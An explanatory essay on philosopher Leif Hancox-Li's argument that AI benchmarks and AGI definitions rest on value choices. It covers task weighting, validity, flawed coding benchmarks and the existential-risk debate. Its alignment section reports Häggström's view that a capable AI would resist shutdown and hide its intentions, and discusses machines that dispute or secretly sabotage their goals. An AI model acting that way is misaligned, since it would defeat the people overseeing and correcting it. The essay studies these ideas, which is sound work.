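# Leif Hancox-Li on the values built into AI evaluation and red-teaming

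## Hancox-Li's work and the ideas it rests on

Leif Hancox-Li is a philosopher of science who became a data scientist and then a professional tester of AI systems, mainly large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. He argues that measuring a machine's intelligence always involves ethical and political choices, including which abilities matter enough to test and what a good score should predict outside the test. Evidence alone cannot settle these choices, and people who present their tests as purely technical have still made them, usually without saying so. Hancox-Li wants the people who build tests to state their choices openly so that others can dispute them. He does not conclude that measurement is hopeless or that every score is a matter of opinion. He developed most of this argument with Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance in New York.

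AI developers test their systems in several ways. A benchmark combines one or more datasets with a metric for comparing how models perform on tasks. It might contain a thousand school arithmetic problems and score each model by the percentage it answers correctly. Red-teaming means probing a system as an adversary would, to find harmful or unwanted behaviour. For example, a tester might pose as a customer and try to get a bank's chatbot to reveal someone else's balance. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model could give serious help towards severe harm. Testers might compare how far an untrained person gets in planning an attack on a water supply with the model and with a search engine alone. These methods overlap, since red-teamers often look for dangerous capabilities and some dangerous-capability evaluations are benchmarks. Hancox-Li's published arguments concern benchmarks,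 though his work has included red-teaming.

Hancox-Li studied physics at the University of Chicago and earned a doctorate in history and philosophy of science at the University of Pittsburgh in 2015, with a dissertation on mathematical modelling in quantum field theory. After some years of teaching and technical writing, he joined the American bank Capital One, where he became a data scientist in 2020. He worked there on explaining the predictions of machine-learning models and later led evaluations of language models. Part of that job was finding out which automatic scoring methods capture what the bank's staff want from a model, which is a practical version of the question in his papers. His papers from 2024 and 2025 list his affiliation as Vijil, a company that helps businesses build and run AI agents. Vijil complained at its public launch that most academic benchmarks are irrelevant to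 business uses and that public test questions leak into training data. Vijil has a commercial reason to make these complaints, and they are about bad benchmarks, while Hancox-Li's argument applies to good ones as well.

### From explanations to evaluation

In his earliest paper on machine learning, *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, Hancox-Li (2020) asked what makes a good explanation of a model's decision, such as a lender's model turning down an application. Researchers have invented many methods for producing these explanations. He argued that what makes one good depends on what it is for. A programmer checking a model's arithmetic needs only an account of the model, but a medical researcher looking for new hypotheses about a disease needs an explanation that reflects something in the world, which Hancox-Li calls a real pattern.

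For that second purpose he wants explanations to be robust, meaning that several methods, at least partly independent of one another, arrive at the same explanation. A single method can fail at any of its steps, so its chance of error grows with each step. When several independent methods agree, the explanation is wrong only if all of them are wrong, and the chance of that is the product of their individual chances of error. For example, three independent methods that are each wrong one time in five will all be wrong together only one time in 125.

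Many explanations do badly by this standard. Hancox-Li cites experiments in which David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola changed a model's inputs very slightly. The predictions stayed stable, but the explanations from two popular methods often changed drastically. He also draws on what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many models can fit the same data about equally well yet work quite differently inside. Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin built a set of such models from data on criminal reoffending. Models that gave less weight to criminal history gave more to race, and vice versa. An organisation with a hundred equally accurate models can pick the one whose explanation looks best to the public or a regulator, which Hancox-Li calls a moral hazard. An experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani gives this worry some support. They generated several explanations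 of one model for bail decisions, all about equally faithful to it, and people found the ones that left out race and gender much more acceptable.

But the multiplication is valid only if the methods are independent, and models that learn from the same data are not fully independent. If the data are skewed, all the models may share the error. Hancox-Li leaves open how far the models in a Rashomon set count as independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the simple calculation implies.

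A year later he turned to the standards by which researchers judge explanation methods. Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, examined methods that give each input to a model a number for how much it mattered. (I. Elizabeth Kumar was then at the University of Utah, and the paper won a best-paper award at FAccT, the main conference on fairness and accountability in computing.) One popular method, SHAP, rests on a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Its designers defend it with axioms, properties that any good explanation supposedly has. One of these requires the importances to add up:

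f(x) = f(x′) + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the model's output for the case being explained, f(x′) is its output for a baseline case, and each φ is the importance of one input. The axiom suits a model in which each input contributes separately. But a model might approve a loan only if the applicant has a steady job and no debts. When an applicant who meets both conditions is compared with a baseline applicant who meets neither, the game-theoretic rule gives each condition half the credit. A reader of the resulting chart would see two separate effects, although the two conditions change the outcome only together.

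Hancox-Li and Kumar argue that the axiom reflects someone's preference for mathematical neatness over a fuller picture of how the inputs interact. That preference suits some purposes and not others, and a proof that only one method satisfies all the axioms makes the choice hard to see. When researchers call a property desirable, Hancox-Li and Kumar ask, "Desirable to whom? For what purposes?" They cite one user study which found that SHAP did little to help data scientists spot obvious problems in their data, and another which found that its explanations fit human intuition well. A single ranking of explanation methods would have to favour one of these uses over the other, so they advise researchers to treat benchmarks and gold standards for explanations with extreme caution or to avoid them. Most of Hancox-Li's later argument about testing language models already appears here, applied to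 explanation methods.

Hancox-Li and Kumar took their framework from feminist epistemology. Its central concept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, is situated knowledge, the idea that what people know reflects their social position. Some writers in this tradition go further, arguing that people with little power often see a social arrangement more accurately than those who run it. Hancox-Li and Kumar rely on this stronger claim when they recommend that people subject to automated decisions help design the explanations. Their criticism of SHAP requires only that different users want different things from an explanation.

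In his 2020 paper, Hancox-Li treated agreement between methods as a sign of truth, while in 2021 he and Kumar distrusted any single authoritative explanation and suggested software that shows several side by side. These views are compatible, because Hancox-Li had asked for agreement only where real patterns matter, and had also suggested that people affected by a decision see a summary of the rival explanations. But the 2021 paper focused less on whether an explanation is true to the world and more on who decides what it is for.

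### The later papers and their authorship

In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) next asked whether machine learning as a field benefits from building everything on one design, the transformer, which underlies today's language models. One of their main worries was path dependence, in which early choices become entrenched by making later alternatives harder to adopt. Software, skills and excitement build up around neural networks, and a researcher who tries a rival approach starts so far behind that nobody learns how well it would have done with the same investment. They expressly set aside the ethical benefits and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds humans across many tasks.

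In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argued that benchmarks depend on ethical choices, using the history of IQ testing as a comparison. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) sorted competing definitions of AGI by the values they assume. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) urged researchers to replace the single goal of AGI with many specific goals.

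Hancox-Li is the sole author of the 2020 paper and the first of two authors in 2021. The 2022 paper lists him and Nic Fishman of Oxford as equal contributors, and the 2023 and 2024 papers list him and Blili-Hamelin the same way. The arguments in these three papers are therefore as much his as his co-author's, although an outsider cannot tell who had which idea. He is third of sixteen authors on the 2025 paper, which marks equal contribution only for the first two, and he is not among its five corresponding authors. It is fair to attribute the paper's overall position to him, but crediting him with a particular passage would be a guess. The passage on value-neutrality is the safest to connect with him because it builds on the 2023 and 2024 papers.

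None of these papers is mainly about red-teaming or dangerous-capability evaluation, so any conclusion about how his position applies to either practice is an inference he might not accept.

### Thick concepts and value-neutrality

The argument about benchmarks starts from the idea in moral philosophy of a thick concept, which both describes and evaluates. Calling someone open-minded describes how they tend to respond to new evidence and also praises them for it. The World Health Organization's definition of health as "a state of complete physical ..." likewise combines facts about a body with a judgement about what condition is good to be in.

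Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson in putting intelligence in the same class. They mean intelligence as a matter of degree, as when one person or program is called more intelligent than another, and not the sense used in "intelligent life on other planets". Someone who ranks one program above another in intelligence describes what the two can do and also praises one of them, and that praise depends on which abilities the speaker values. A pocket calculator beats everyone at long division, but hardly anyone calls it intelligent, perhaps partly because people no longer prize long division.

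A purely technical definition of "intelligence", meant to remove the praise the word implies, can also remove most of what people meant by it. In their 2024 paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues illustrate this with the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 remark that "intelligence is what the tests test". This definition is precise because it leaves so much out, but without what it omits, there is much less reason to measure intelligence. And if a school then uses the score to choose its pupils, calling someone intelligent soon becomes praise again.

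A concept can be thick without carrying ethical values, though. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point out that open-mindedness is praise for how a person forms beliefs, so it carries a standard of good thinking, not an ethical one. To show that intelligence carries ethical values, they also need the premise that the abilities people prize depend on what they want from minds and machines. They make this premise easy to accept by defining ethical values broadly, as considerations about which actions are worth pursuing or which outcomes are worth bringing about. Under that definition, a firm that tests a model on translation because its customers need translations is making an ethical choice, so "ethical" means something milder than most readers will expect.

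Philosophers of science distinguish ethical values from epistemic values, the standards that serve the search for truth. Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, simplicity, consistency, breadth of scope and fruitfulness. Scientists need such standards because data rarely single out one theory. Any number of curves pass through the same ten points on a graph, and a researcher who draws the smoothest one is relying on simplicity as well as on the data. For a benchmark, whether the answer key contains mistakes is an epistemic question, while whether the questions should come in Swahili as well as English is at least partly an ethical one. Hancox-Li and his co-authors call a decision value-laden when it depends on ethical, social or political judgements, and not on evidence alone.

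Hancox-Li argues against the thesis that ethical, social and political values have no place in scientific reasoning, where only evidence and epistemic values may count. In an appendix, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li separate this thesis from the more familiar claim that technology is neutral. People who make that claim often mean that a tool can be put to good or bad use, as a hammer can hang a picture or serve as a weapon. The truth of the thesis about science does not depend on the claim about tools. A benchmark for persuasive writing could help a charity or a fraudster, so it is neutral in the way a hammer is, but somebody still judged persuasion worth measuring and decided whose change of mind would count as success. Examples of good or bad uses of AI therefore have little bearing on his argument.

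He also rejects only part of the thesis. He and Blili-Hamelin hold that ethical values belong in decisions about what to test and what kind of validity to demand, but that only epistemic values should govern how researchers evaluate the work after that. For example, someone who thinks a benchmark neglects safety can argue for different tasks before the test begins, but should not drop inconvenient answers once the results are in.

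## How ethical choices enter a benchmark

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li base their argument on comparing benchmarks and IQ tests as ways of measuring, leaving aside whether machines think like people. An IQ test gives everyone the same group of tasks, such as defining words, solving visual puzzles and repeating strings of digits, then scores each task and combines the scores. A benchmark does much the same with models. Both describe what a person or model can do, and also rank performances as better or worse.

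To rank systems, test designers must choose the tasks, how much each one counts, and what a score should indicate about the world outside the test. A popular test also affects what people work on next, so designers must choose whether to reinforce the methods that already dominate, either deliberately or by habit. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that evidence alone doesn't settle any of these choices, because they depend partly on which outcomes people want.

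### Tasks and weights

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon developed the first IQ test in 1905 to help institutions identify pupils with learning difficulties. British schools later used intelligence tests to sort children into more and less academic secondary education, and doctors now use cognitive tests to help detect dementia. These purposes favour different tasks, since a memory test that helps a doctor may be of little use to a school deciding who would benefit from studying Latin. Psychologists can test how well a task serves a given purpose, but they can't determine by experiment which purpose matters most.

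Designers of language benchmarks also have to choose which tasks to include and how to report the scores. SuperGLUE, released in 2019, combined eight English tasks and averaged the scores into a single number, which its designers presented as a measure of progress towards general-purpose language understanding. Deborah Raji and colleagues later objected that no benchmark could cover language understanding in general, and that convenience seemed to have guided the choice of tasks. The designers of HELM, released in 2022, chose tasks to represent socially important uses of language models. They included toxicity detection, which SuperGLUE left out, and reported several measures besides accuracy so that these would not be neglected. They acknowledged that their selection was incomplete and that reporting so many separate results makes models harder to rank.

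An average looks neutral because it treats all tasks alike, but equal weights are still weights. Suppose model A scores 90 on coding and 60 on toxicity detection, while model B scores 75 and 80. With equal weights A gets 75 and B gets 77.5, so B leads. If coding counts for 70% and toxicity detection for 30%, A gets 81 and B gets 76.5, so A leads. More generally, if coding has weight w and toxicity detection has the rest, the totals are:

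A = 90w + 60(1 − w) = 60 + 30w

B = 75w + 80(1 − w) = 80 − 5w

The two are equal when w is 4/7, or about 57%. A software company might reasonably put more weight than that on coding, and a company that moderates an online forum might put less, without either being wrong about what the models can do. But if A had beaten B on both tasks, it would lead whatever the weights, and only a different choice of tasks could change the order.

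Something similar happened in a real benchmark. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents (models that work through a task with software tools) can do 240 projects, most of them freelance jobs, at least as well as the human professionals who completed them. Its main measure counts every project equally, and by that measure xAI's Grok 4 beat OpenAI's GPT-5 by 2.1% to 1.7%. Another measure adds up the prices of the projects each model completed, and it reversed the order, with GPT-5 ahead by $1,180 to $858. The first gap amounts to five projects against four, so neither result is strong evidence of which model was better.

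A defender of neutral science could reply that a result can be objective even if the topic was chosen for ethical reasons. A medical researcher may study malaria because it kills children, but whether a drug clears the parasite is a matter of fact. The reply works for the four separate scores in the invented example, and even for the statement that A leads when coding counts for 70%. It fails for the claim that A is simply the better model, because that claim has no definite meaning until someone chooses the weights. How people report results therefore matters a great deal, since a leaderboard with one overall number encourages readers to make that claim.

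A bolder reply is to let statistics define what the test measures. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and the psychologist Charles Spearman used this pattern to estimate a single hidden factor, known as g. Researchers now attribute up to nearly half of the variation in IQ scores to it. Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham proposed making g the object of intelligence research because it comes from statistical observation rather than anyone's idea of a clever person. They also found it in data from 31 non-Western nations.

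Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li answer that g covers only the most general level of mental ability. The next level down consists of families of abilities, such as working memory, and the lowest consists of single tasks, such as repeating digits. Psychologists disagree about how to divide up the families. Benchmarks mostly resemble these lower levels. The psychologist Ian Deary also reports long-standing worries that g might change with the set of tasks researchers use to estimate it. Warne and Burningham's result makes it hard to dismiss g as one culture's invention. But a factor's being real doesn't settle how anyone should use it, and the same would be true of a general factor in AI systems. A school that selects pupils by g has judged that general ability should count for more than effort or musical talent, and correlations between test scores can't show that it should.

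### What a score should predict

Designers must also decide what would make a score trustworthy. A test has internal validity if its results are consistent within the test, for example if a model that does well on some examples does equally well on others from the same dataset. External validity is how far the results hold for, or relate to, things outside the test. According to Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, machine-learning researchers typically check only internal validity, by holding back a random part of a dataset and testing the model on it.

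Supporters of IQ tests have long relied on external validity, pointing out that scores predict health, education and success at work. The psychologist Arthur Jensen wrote that such tests are valid if they help to predict how well a person performs in "a larger, more important sphere of activity", so his standard includes a judgement about which activities are important. Few people would have accepted IQ as a measure of intelligence if it had predicted only how fast someone solves crosswords.

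A benchmark's designers have to choose which real-world settings its scores should apply to. Suppose they use posts by Americans to build a test of how well systems detect abusive comments. A system that scores well might do well on American forums and poorly on Nigerian ones. Researchers can measure how scores relate to results in each setting, but whether to spend money on collecting and labelling Nigerian posts depends partly on whom the designers want to protect. They could also check whether the test agrees with other tests of the same thing, or whether its content fits what experts mean by abuse. Nobody has time to pursue every check equally, and Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that designers cannot trade one off against another without asking which practical goals matter more.

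Some failures of validity, however, have nothing to do with ethics. In SWE-bench Verified, a model writes fixes for 500 problems from real software projects, and hidden tests check whether each fix works. OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) why it had stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. Its reviewers had examined 138 problems that one of its models, o3, did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark. In one case the hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so working solutions that used another name failed. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could also reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem text from memory, so all of them had seen part of the test in training.

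OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. People can agree that a test which rejects working code is a bad test of coding, whether they think coding is the most useful thing a model can do or wish nobody would automate it. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li have no reason to disagree, since they treat accuracy as an epistemic value. But the case is a warning to anyone who uses their argument, because it shows that a benchmark can be bad even if its designers haven't hidden any ethical choice.

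### How a test can entrench its winners

IQ tests can help make their own predictions come true. If a school gives more resources to children with high scores, those children tend to do better on later tests. The first test then seems to have predicted a difference that the school helped create. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also cite research on American teachers who wrongly expected less of Black pupils, which may have discouraged the pupils and lowered their results.

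Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li see a similar loop in machine learning. Researchers build models that do well on popular benchmarks, investors and universities support the kinds of models that win, and that support helps those kinds win again. The design of the tests may contribute, since seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involved matching sequences of text, which suits transformers. They ask how much this helped transformers become dominant but give no estimate.

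Fishman and Hancox-Li had described the takeover a year earlier. From around 2015, neural networks with many layers largely displaced other methods in research on images and language. Transformers, first designed for translation, then began to replace the different kinds of neural network used in each field. By 2022, transformers held the top five places on ImageNet, the best-known test of image recognition.

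A method can win in this way without being the best one available. Fishman and Hancox-Li mention research on teaching models to judge how similar two things are, where a decade of apparent progress nearly vanished once someone accounted for the newer methods' greater computing power. They also cite a team that gave an older type of image model, the convolutional network, some of the engineering improvements that transformers had received. It became competitive with transformers on large collections of images. This suggests that part of the transformers' lead came from the effort people had put into them, and that the lead was not so hard to overcome, at least for another neural network that could use the same software. A method that wasn't a neural network would need far more work.

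So far this might be a purely scientific problem about how much to explore and how much to exploit what already works. When the alternatives disappear, scientists who use machine learning can no longer check a conclusion by reaching it with several different methods. The problem becomes ethical as well when a few models make decisions about many people. Fishman and Hancox-Li draw on Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that an arbitrary decision becomes a different sort of wrong when one system repeats it everywhere. If one employer rejects an applicant for an arbitrary reason, she can apply to another, but if every employer uses the same model, they may all reject her. Fishman and Hancox-Li also count it as a benefit that researchers with a shared design can read one another's papers and borrow one another's techniques.

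Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reduce the matter to whether a benchmark should compare models as they are now or try to estimate how they would compare if each type had received the same tuning, computing power and investment. They do not insist on either. A hospital that needs a model next month should care about the first comparison, while a public body deciding which research to fund has good reason to care about the second, even though nobody can measure it directly.

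### Where ethical values should stop

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that ethical values belong in the background choices made before an evaluation, while only epistemic values belong in the evaluation itself. The Remote Labor Index is a good test of whether anyone can maintain that separation.

The index's designers made many background choices. They measured work that people pay for, and covered 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork. They left out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and jobs whose results graders could not easily inspect in a web browser. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the index therefore leans towards design, video and audio. They add that the projects are self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could take over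 whole professions. Convenience explains many of these exclusions better than ethics does. Somebody still had to judge the remaining projects a good enough stand-in for remote work, but that judgement has fairly little ethical content.

In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. By mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the figure was 15.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a later model, gives a score of 41.3%. This rise is an empirical finding, so even a critic who thinks the index measures the wrong kind of work has to accept that agents became much better at it.

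The people who run the index have also applied epistemic standards strictly. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human graders with an AI judge, which scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with the humans' 6.25%. The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly, but the Center kept the human graders because it wanted to know how much work the agents could really do.

Graders decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept the work, so every result includes a judgement about how good is good enough. Mazeika and colleagues report that their graders agreed 94.4% of the time. That figure is less impressive because almost all the work failed in the first round, and graders can easily agree to reject a corrupted file, or an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

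The conditions of the test also changed after the first results. Agents originally had one hour for each project, according to Brand and Burnham. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, better software and a second agent to criticise their drafts. These changes probably account for some but hardly all of the rise, since Anthropic gives 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 41.3% for its successor. The Center for AI Safety also set a spending limit of $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The median project had cost $200 when a human did it. A $150 limit is sensible for testing whether AI can do the work at all, but a lower one might be better for testing whether AI will undercut freelancers. Setting the limit is the kind of background choice Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li have in mind, but it came up after the research had begun.

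So the line between ethics and evidence works better as a rule about reasons than as a sequence with ethics first and evidence afterwards. Ethical values can help designers decide which question to test, even halfway through, but they are not a reason to believe one answer rather than another. Designers who change the time limit have changed the question a little, and they keep to the rule if they tell readers about it. Inductive risk is a harder case, because the seriousness of a possible mistake bears on how much evidence researchers should demand, and so an ethical value does affect whether they accept an answer.

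### Documentation and ethics review

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li recommend that designers explain in a benchmark's paper or documentation why they chose its tasks, which kinds of validity they checked, and which methods the benchmark might favour. People who need a benchmark could then pick one that suits their purpose. For instance, a bank choosing a model for customer service could see that a test covers only American English and look for another. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite HELM as a good example of explaining the choice of tasks, though its designers admitted that much work remained on the validity of its datasets.

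Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also want ethics reviewers at conferences to examine these choices. When they wrote, the main machine-learning conferences already asked researchers to consider how others might use their work and how they had treated human subjects. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li suggest adding guidelines on task selection, validity and path dependence, and publishing lists of accepted papers that handle these issues especially well. They acknowledge that nobody has shown how ethics review of benchmarks affects what researchers do, and that reviewers have few good examples to judge by.

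Neither remedy would have helped SWE-bench Verified much. Three experts had checked each of its problems before release, and the remaining flaws were found only when at least six engineers reviewed each suspicious problem again. Benchmarks need that kind of technical audit no matter what values their designers disclose. Documentation would help more with weights, especially if designers also published the separate scores so that readers could apply their own weights.

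Path dependence is the hardest of these problems to fix through documentation. A designer can acknowledge that a benchmark favours transformers, but one person's disclosure doesn't fund work on other architectures. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li call for changes in how institutions fund and reward research, and leave the question of which changes would help to future work.

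## The dispute over general capability and existential risk

People trying to build AGI have to decide which abilities it should have, and they disagree. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that each choice makes some goals look more important than others. That paper and the 2025 one against AGI as a main goal are both relevant to the debate about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many people who fear that AI could cause such a disaster think the danger grows with general capability, and they want to measure that capability.

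### What definitions of AGI assume

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed testing whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1 million in several months. Caring for an elderly parent without pay would not count toward either standard. The 2025 paper by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on an even narrower standard, under which OpenAI will have achieved AGI only when its systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Discovering a vaccine and giving it away would not help a system meet that standard.

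Definitions also differ on whether to include physical tasks. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, suggested that a machine should be able to go into an average American home and make coffee. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, although checking whether a machine has made coffee is no harder than marking an essay.

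Most people who use the term AGI insist on generality, meaning competence across many kinds of task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread concern about existential risk from AI, does not require generality. He asks whether machines could match or exceed what human intelligence achieves, with any mix of abilities. He also does not require a single mind, since firms and countries solve problems too. Most benchmarks, however, test one model working alone. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suspect that a field trying to match a good committee rather than a clever individual would have built quite different systems, though they admit that these are hard to picture.

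The choice that matters most for existential risk is the instrumentality thesis, the view that intelligence is skill at reaching goals, whatever the goals are. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned this view into a formula for "universal intelligence":

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment it might face, and V is the total reward it can expect there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves that environment's weight. The sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate. The 2025 paper gives universal intelligence as an example of a definition that is presumed to be neutral. The formula is exact, but weighting environments by simplicity is still a choice, and it makes a trivial puzzle count for far more than a hospital ward. That choice hardly matters if the aim is a theory covering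 every possible agent, but it matters a great deal if anyone uses the theory to decide what to build.

*Unsocial Intelligence* describes an alternative in which intelligence includes the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. A machine with that ability could disagree with the people who set its task. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat the choice between obedient machines and machines that help set goals as a question of values, which a definition of intelligence should not settle by default.

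### One scale for progress and risk

Morris and colleagues wanted a shared scale for comparing models, measuring progress towards AGI and assessing risks. Their levels grade a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that the best scale for measuring progress may not be the best one for assessing risk, because assessing risk requires a judgement about which risks matter most. Someone worried about engineered viruses would want tests of laboratory biology, while someone worried about wrongful arrests would want to know how often a face-recognition system mistakes one person for another. A model might move up a level by getting better at translation, which wouldn't help either of them assess the risk they worry about.

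They also find an unstated preference in *Levels of AGI*. Morris and colleagues reject Suleyman's money-making test partly because it might introduce alignment risks, the risks that a system will pursue goals its makers did not intend. Their definition is therefore partly meant to avoid those risks, although they don't list this among their aims.

This argument shows that a single scale needs a defence, but it does not show that the scale fails. If skill in virology rises along with other capabilities, a general scale could give useful warning about viruses, and researchers can check whether they rise together. Morris and colleagues also proposed a separate set of levels for how much autonomy people give a system, so they did not expect to assess risk with the capability scale alone.

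### Whether to improve the definition or drop the goal

The 2025 paper describes six traps for researchers choosing goals and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse. Three bear directly on measurement. One is presuming that a goal such as universal intelligence is value-neutral. Another is "generality debt", which builds up when researchers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including handling many tasks, handling tasks missing from the training data, and accepting many kinds of input. A model can do well by one of these and badly by another, and most papers don't specify which meaning they use.

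The remaining measurement trap is bad science. If nobody has said what would count as AGI, almost any result can count as progress towards it. For example, the paper cites researchers who described a model as showing signs of "imagination" because it could connect objects with a wider scene. It also criticizes researchers for exploring their data freely and then presenting their findings as if they had set out to test them. These criticisms are sound, but they also apply to plenty of work that never mentions AGI. The paper relies on examples, but showing that pursuing AGI makes these problems worse would require comparing research that aims at it with research that doesn't.

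The paper proposes setting many highly specific goals. Funders would spread computing power over different problems and methods, and nobody would have to agree on a single goal. The paper allows that a crisis such as climate change may call for a strong consensus, but it argues against researchers assuming from the start that they need one.

An obvious reply is that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. The paper concedes that Morris and colleagues avoid some of the traps, and that others might do better still. It objects that people usually want AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, which a plurality of goals would prevent. This will persuade only readers who already prefer plurality. A stronger objection is that the words "intelligence" and "general" carry so much promise that careful definitions won't stop companies from exploiting them. The paper adds that if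 the field must have one overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. But that goal is at least as vague as AGI and would also need to be broken down into specific aims.

### Where alignment researchers disagree

Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out the usual case for worrying about existential risk. It is possible to build a machine far better than humans at the kinds of thinking that would help it take over the world, and this may happen fairly soon. Unless people make sure the machine's goals match human values, it may develop very different goals and put them before human welfare.

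Neither of the papers Hancox-Li co-wrote estimates how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe or tries to refute the risk in its main text. They question the priority the risk receives and how people invoke it. *Unsocial Intelligence* refers to "so-called" existential risk, contrasts it with the harm AI already does, and cites critics who think policymakers give it too much attention. The 2025 paper warns that people can use utopian hopes or dystopian fears about AGI to demand more power and resources.

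However, priorities are hard to discuss without probabilities. The subject gets too much attention if the chance that AI will kill everyone this century is one in a billion, and probably too little if it is one in ten. Anyone who says the priority is wrong is relying on some estimate, unless they think the attention does no good. Häggström complains that AI ethicists who reject existential risk rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for it. He doesn't discuss Hancox-Li, whose papers don't reject existential risk but do leave out the estimate needed to judge its priority.

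Häggström also doubts that fear of extinction draws attention away from present harms. He cites a study by Erich Grunewald, who found that AI ethics gained attention and resources during 2023, after two open letters had drawn wide attention to existential risk. This evidence is weak, because many other things happened that year, including the release of GPT-4. In an experiment by Daniel Friedrich, people who had first read about AI safety gave more support to work on present-day problems. Neither finding supports the idea that one concern must grow at the other's expense.

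The two sides are most likely to misunderstand each other over the instrumentality thesis. Bostrom uses a related claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. His famous example is a machine that turns the world into paperclips because making them is its only final goal. The orthogonality thesis implies that such a machine is possible, not that people should build machines that never question their goals. Most who accept the thesis think that such a machine would be a catastrophe. If intelligence were redefined to include good judgement about goals, the paperclip machine would count as less intelligent, but it would be just as good at making paperclips and just as dangerous.

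Worries about generality also don't affect Bostrom's argument, since it requires neither a general intelligence nor an individual one, as *Unsocial Intelligence* itself points out. Häggström's version likewise refers only to the abilities that would help a machine take over. Hancox-Li's position has more force against forecasts of when a machine takeover might happen. Häggström admits that he is better than GPT-4 at some things and worse at others, and that it is "far from obvious" how to weigh them against each other. He therefore focuses on one ability, doing AI research, because a machine that had it could speed up its own development. Hancox-Li and his co-authors recommend this sort of specific choice, made for a stated reason.

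The suggestion in *Unsocial Intelligence* that machines might dispute their goals is more troubling to alignment researchers. Häggström expects a sufficiently intelligent AI to protect whatever final goal it has, to resist being switched off, and perhaps to hide its intentions until it is strong enough to win. A machine that had formed its own view of what is worthwhile and decided how to resist its instructions could be what he fears. But a machine could also object without resisting, for example by telling a company that a plan will hurt its workers and then leaving the decision to people. *Unsocial Intelligence* doesn't distinguish this from secretly sabotaging the plan, and the hope it expresses for dissenting machines is much easier to defend if they object openly.

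The AI ethics and AI safety camps disagree less about whether to race towards AGI than their quarrels suggest. Many alignment researchers now want to slow the development of more capable systems, and Häggström regards the two camps as natural allies against people who want to speed it up. He acknowledges that the heads of the leading AI companies gave a reason for distrust when they signed a statement about the risk of extinction and then carried on racing.

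### Scores modelled on human tests

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many colleagues published *A Definition of AGI*, which tries to make the term precise. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. They took ten broad abilities, including mathematics, working memory and speed, from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, with zero for storing long-term memories.

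This definition is specific, and the ten separate scores are useful because they showed that GPT-5 lacked one ability almost completely. The total is easier to criticise, because equal weights make speed matter as much as mathematics and the list of abilities is based on how people differ from one another. A model that can't form memories might get by with written notes, and the score wouldn't reflect this. The total is also a poor guide to danger. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to agree, since they use separate terms for AI that could create a pandemic or carry out serious cyberattacks.

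### A common factor in models

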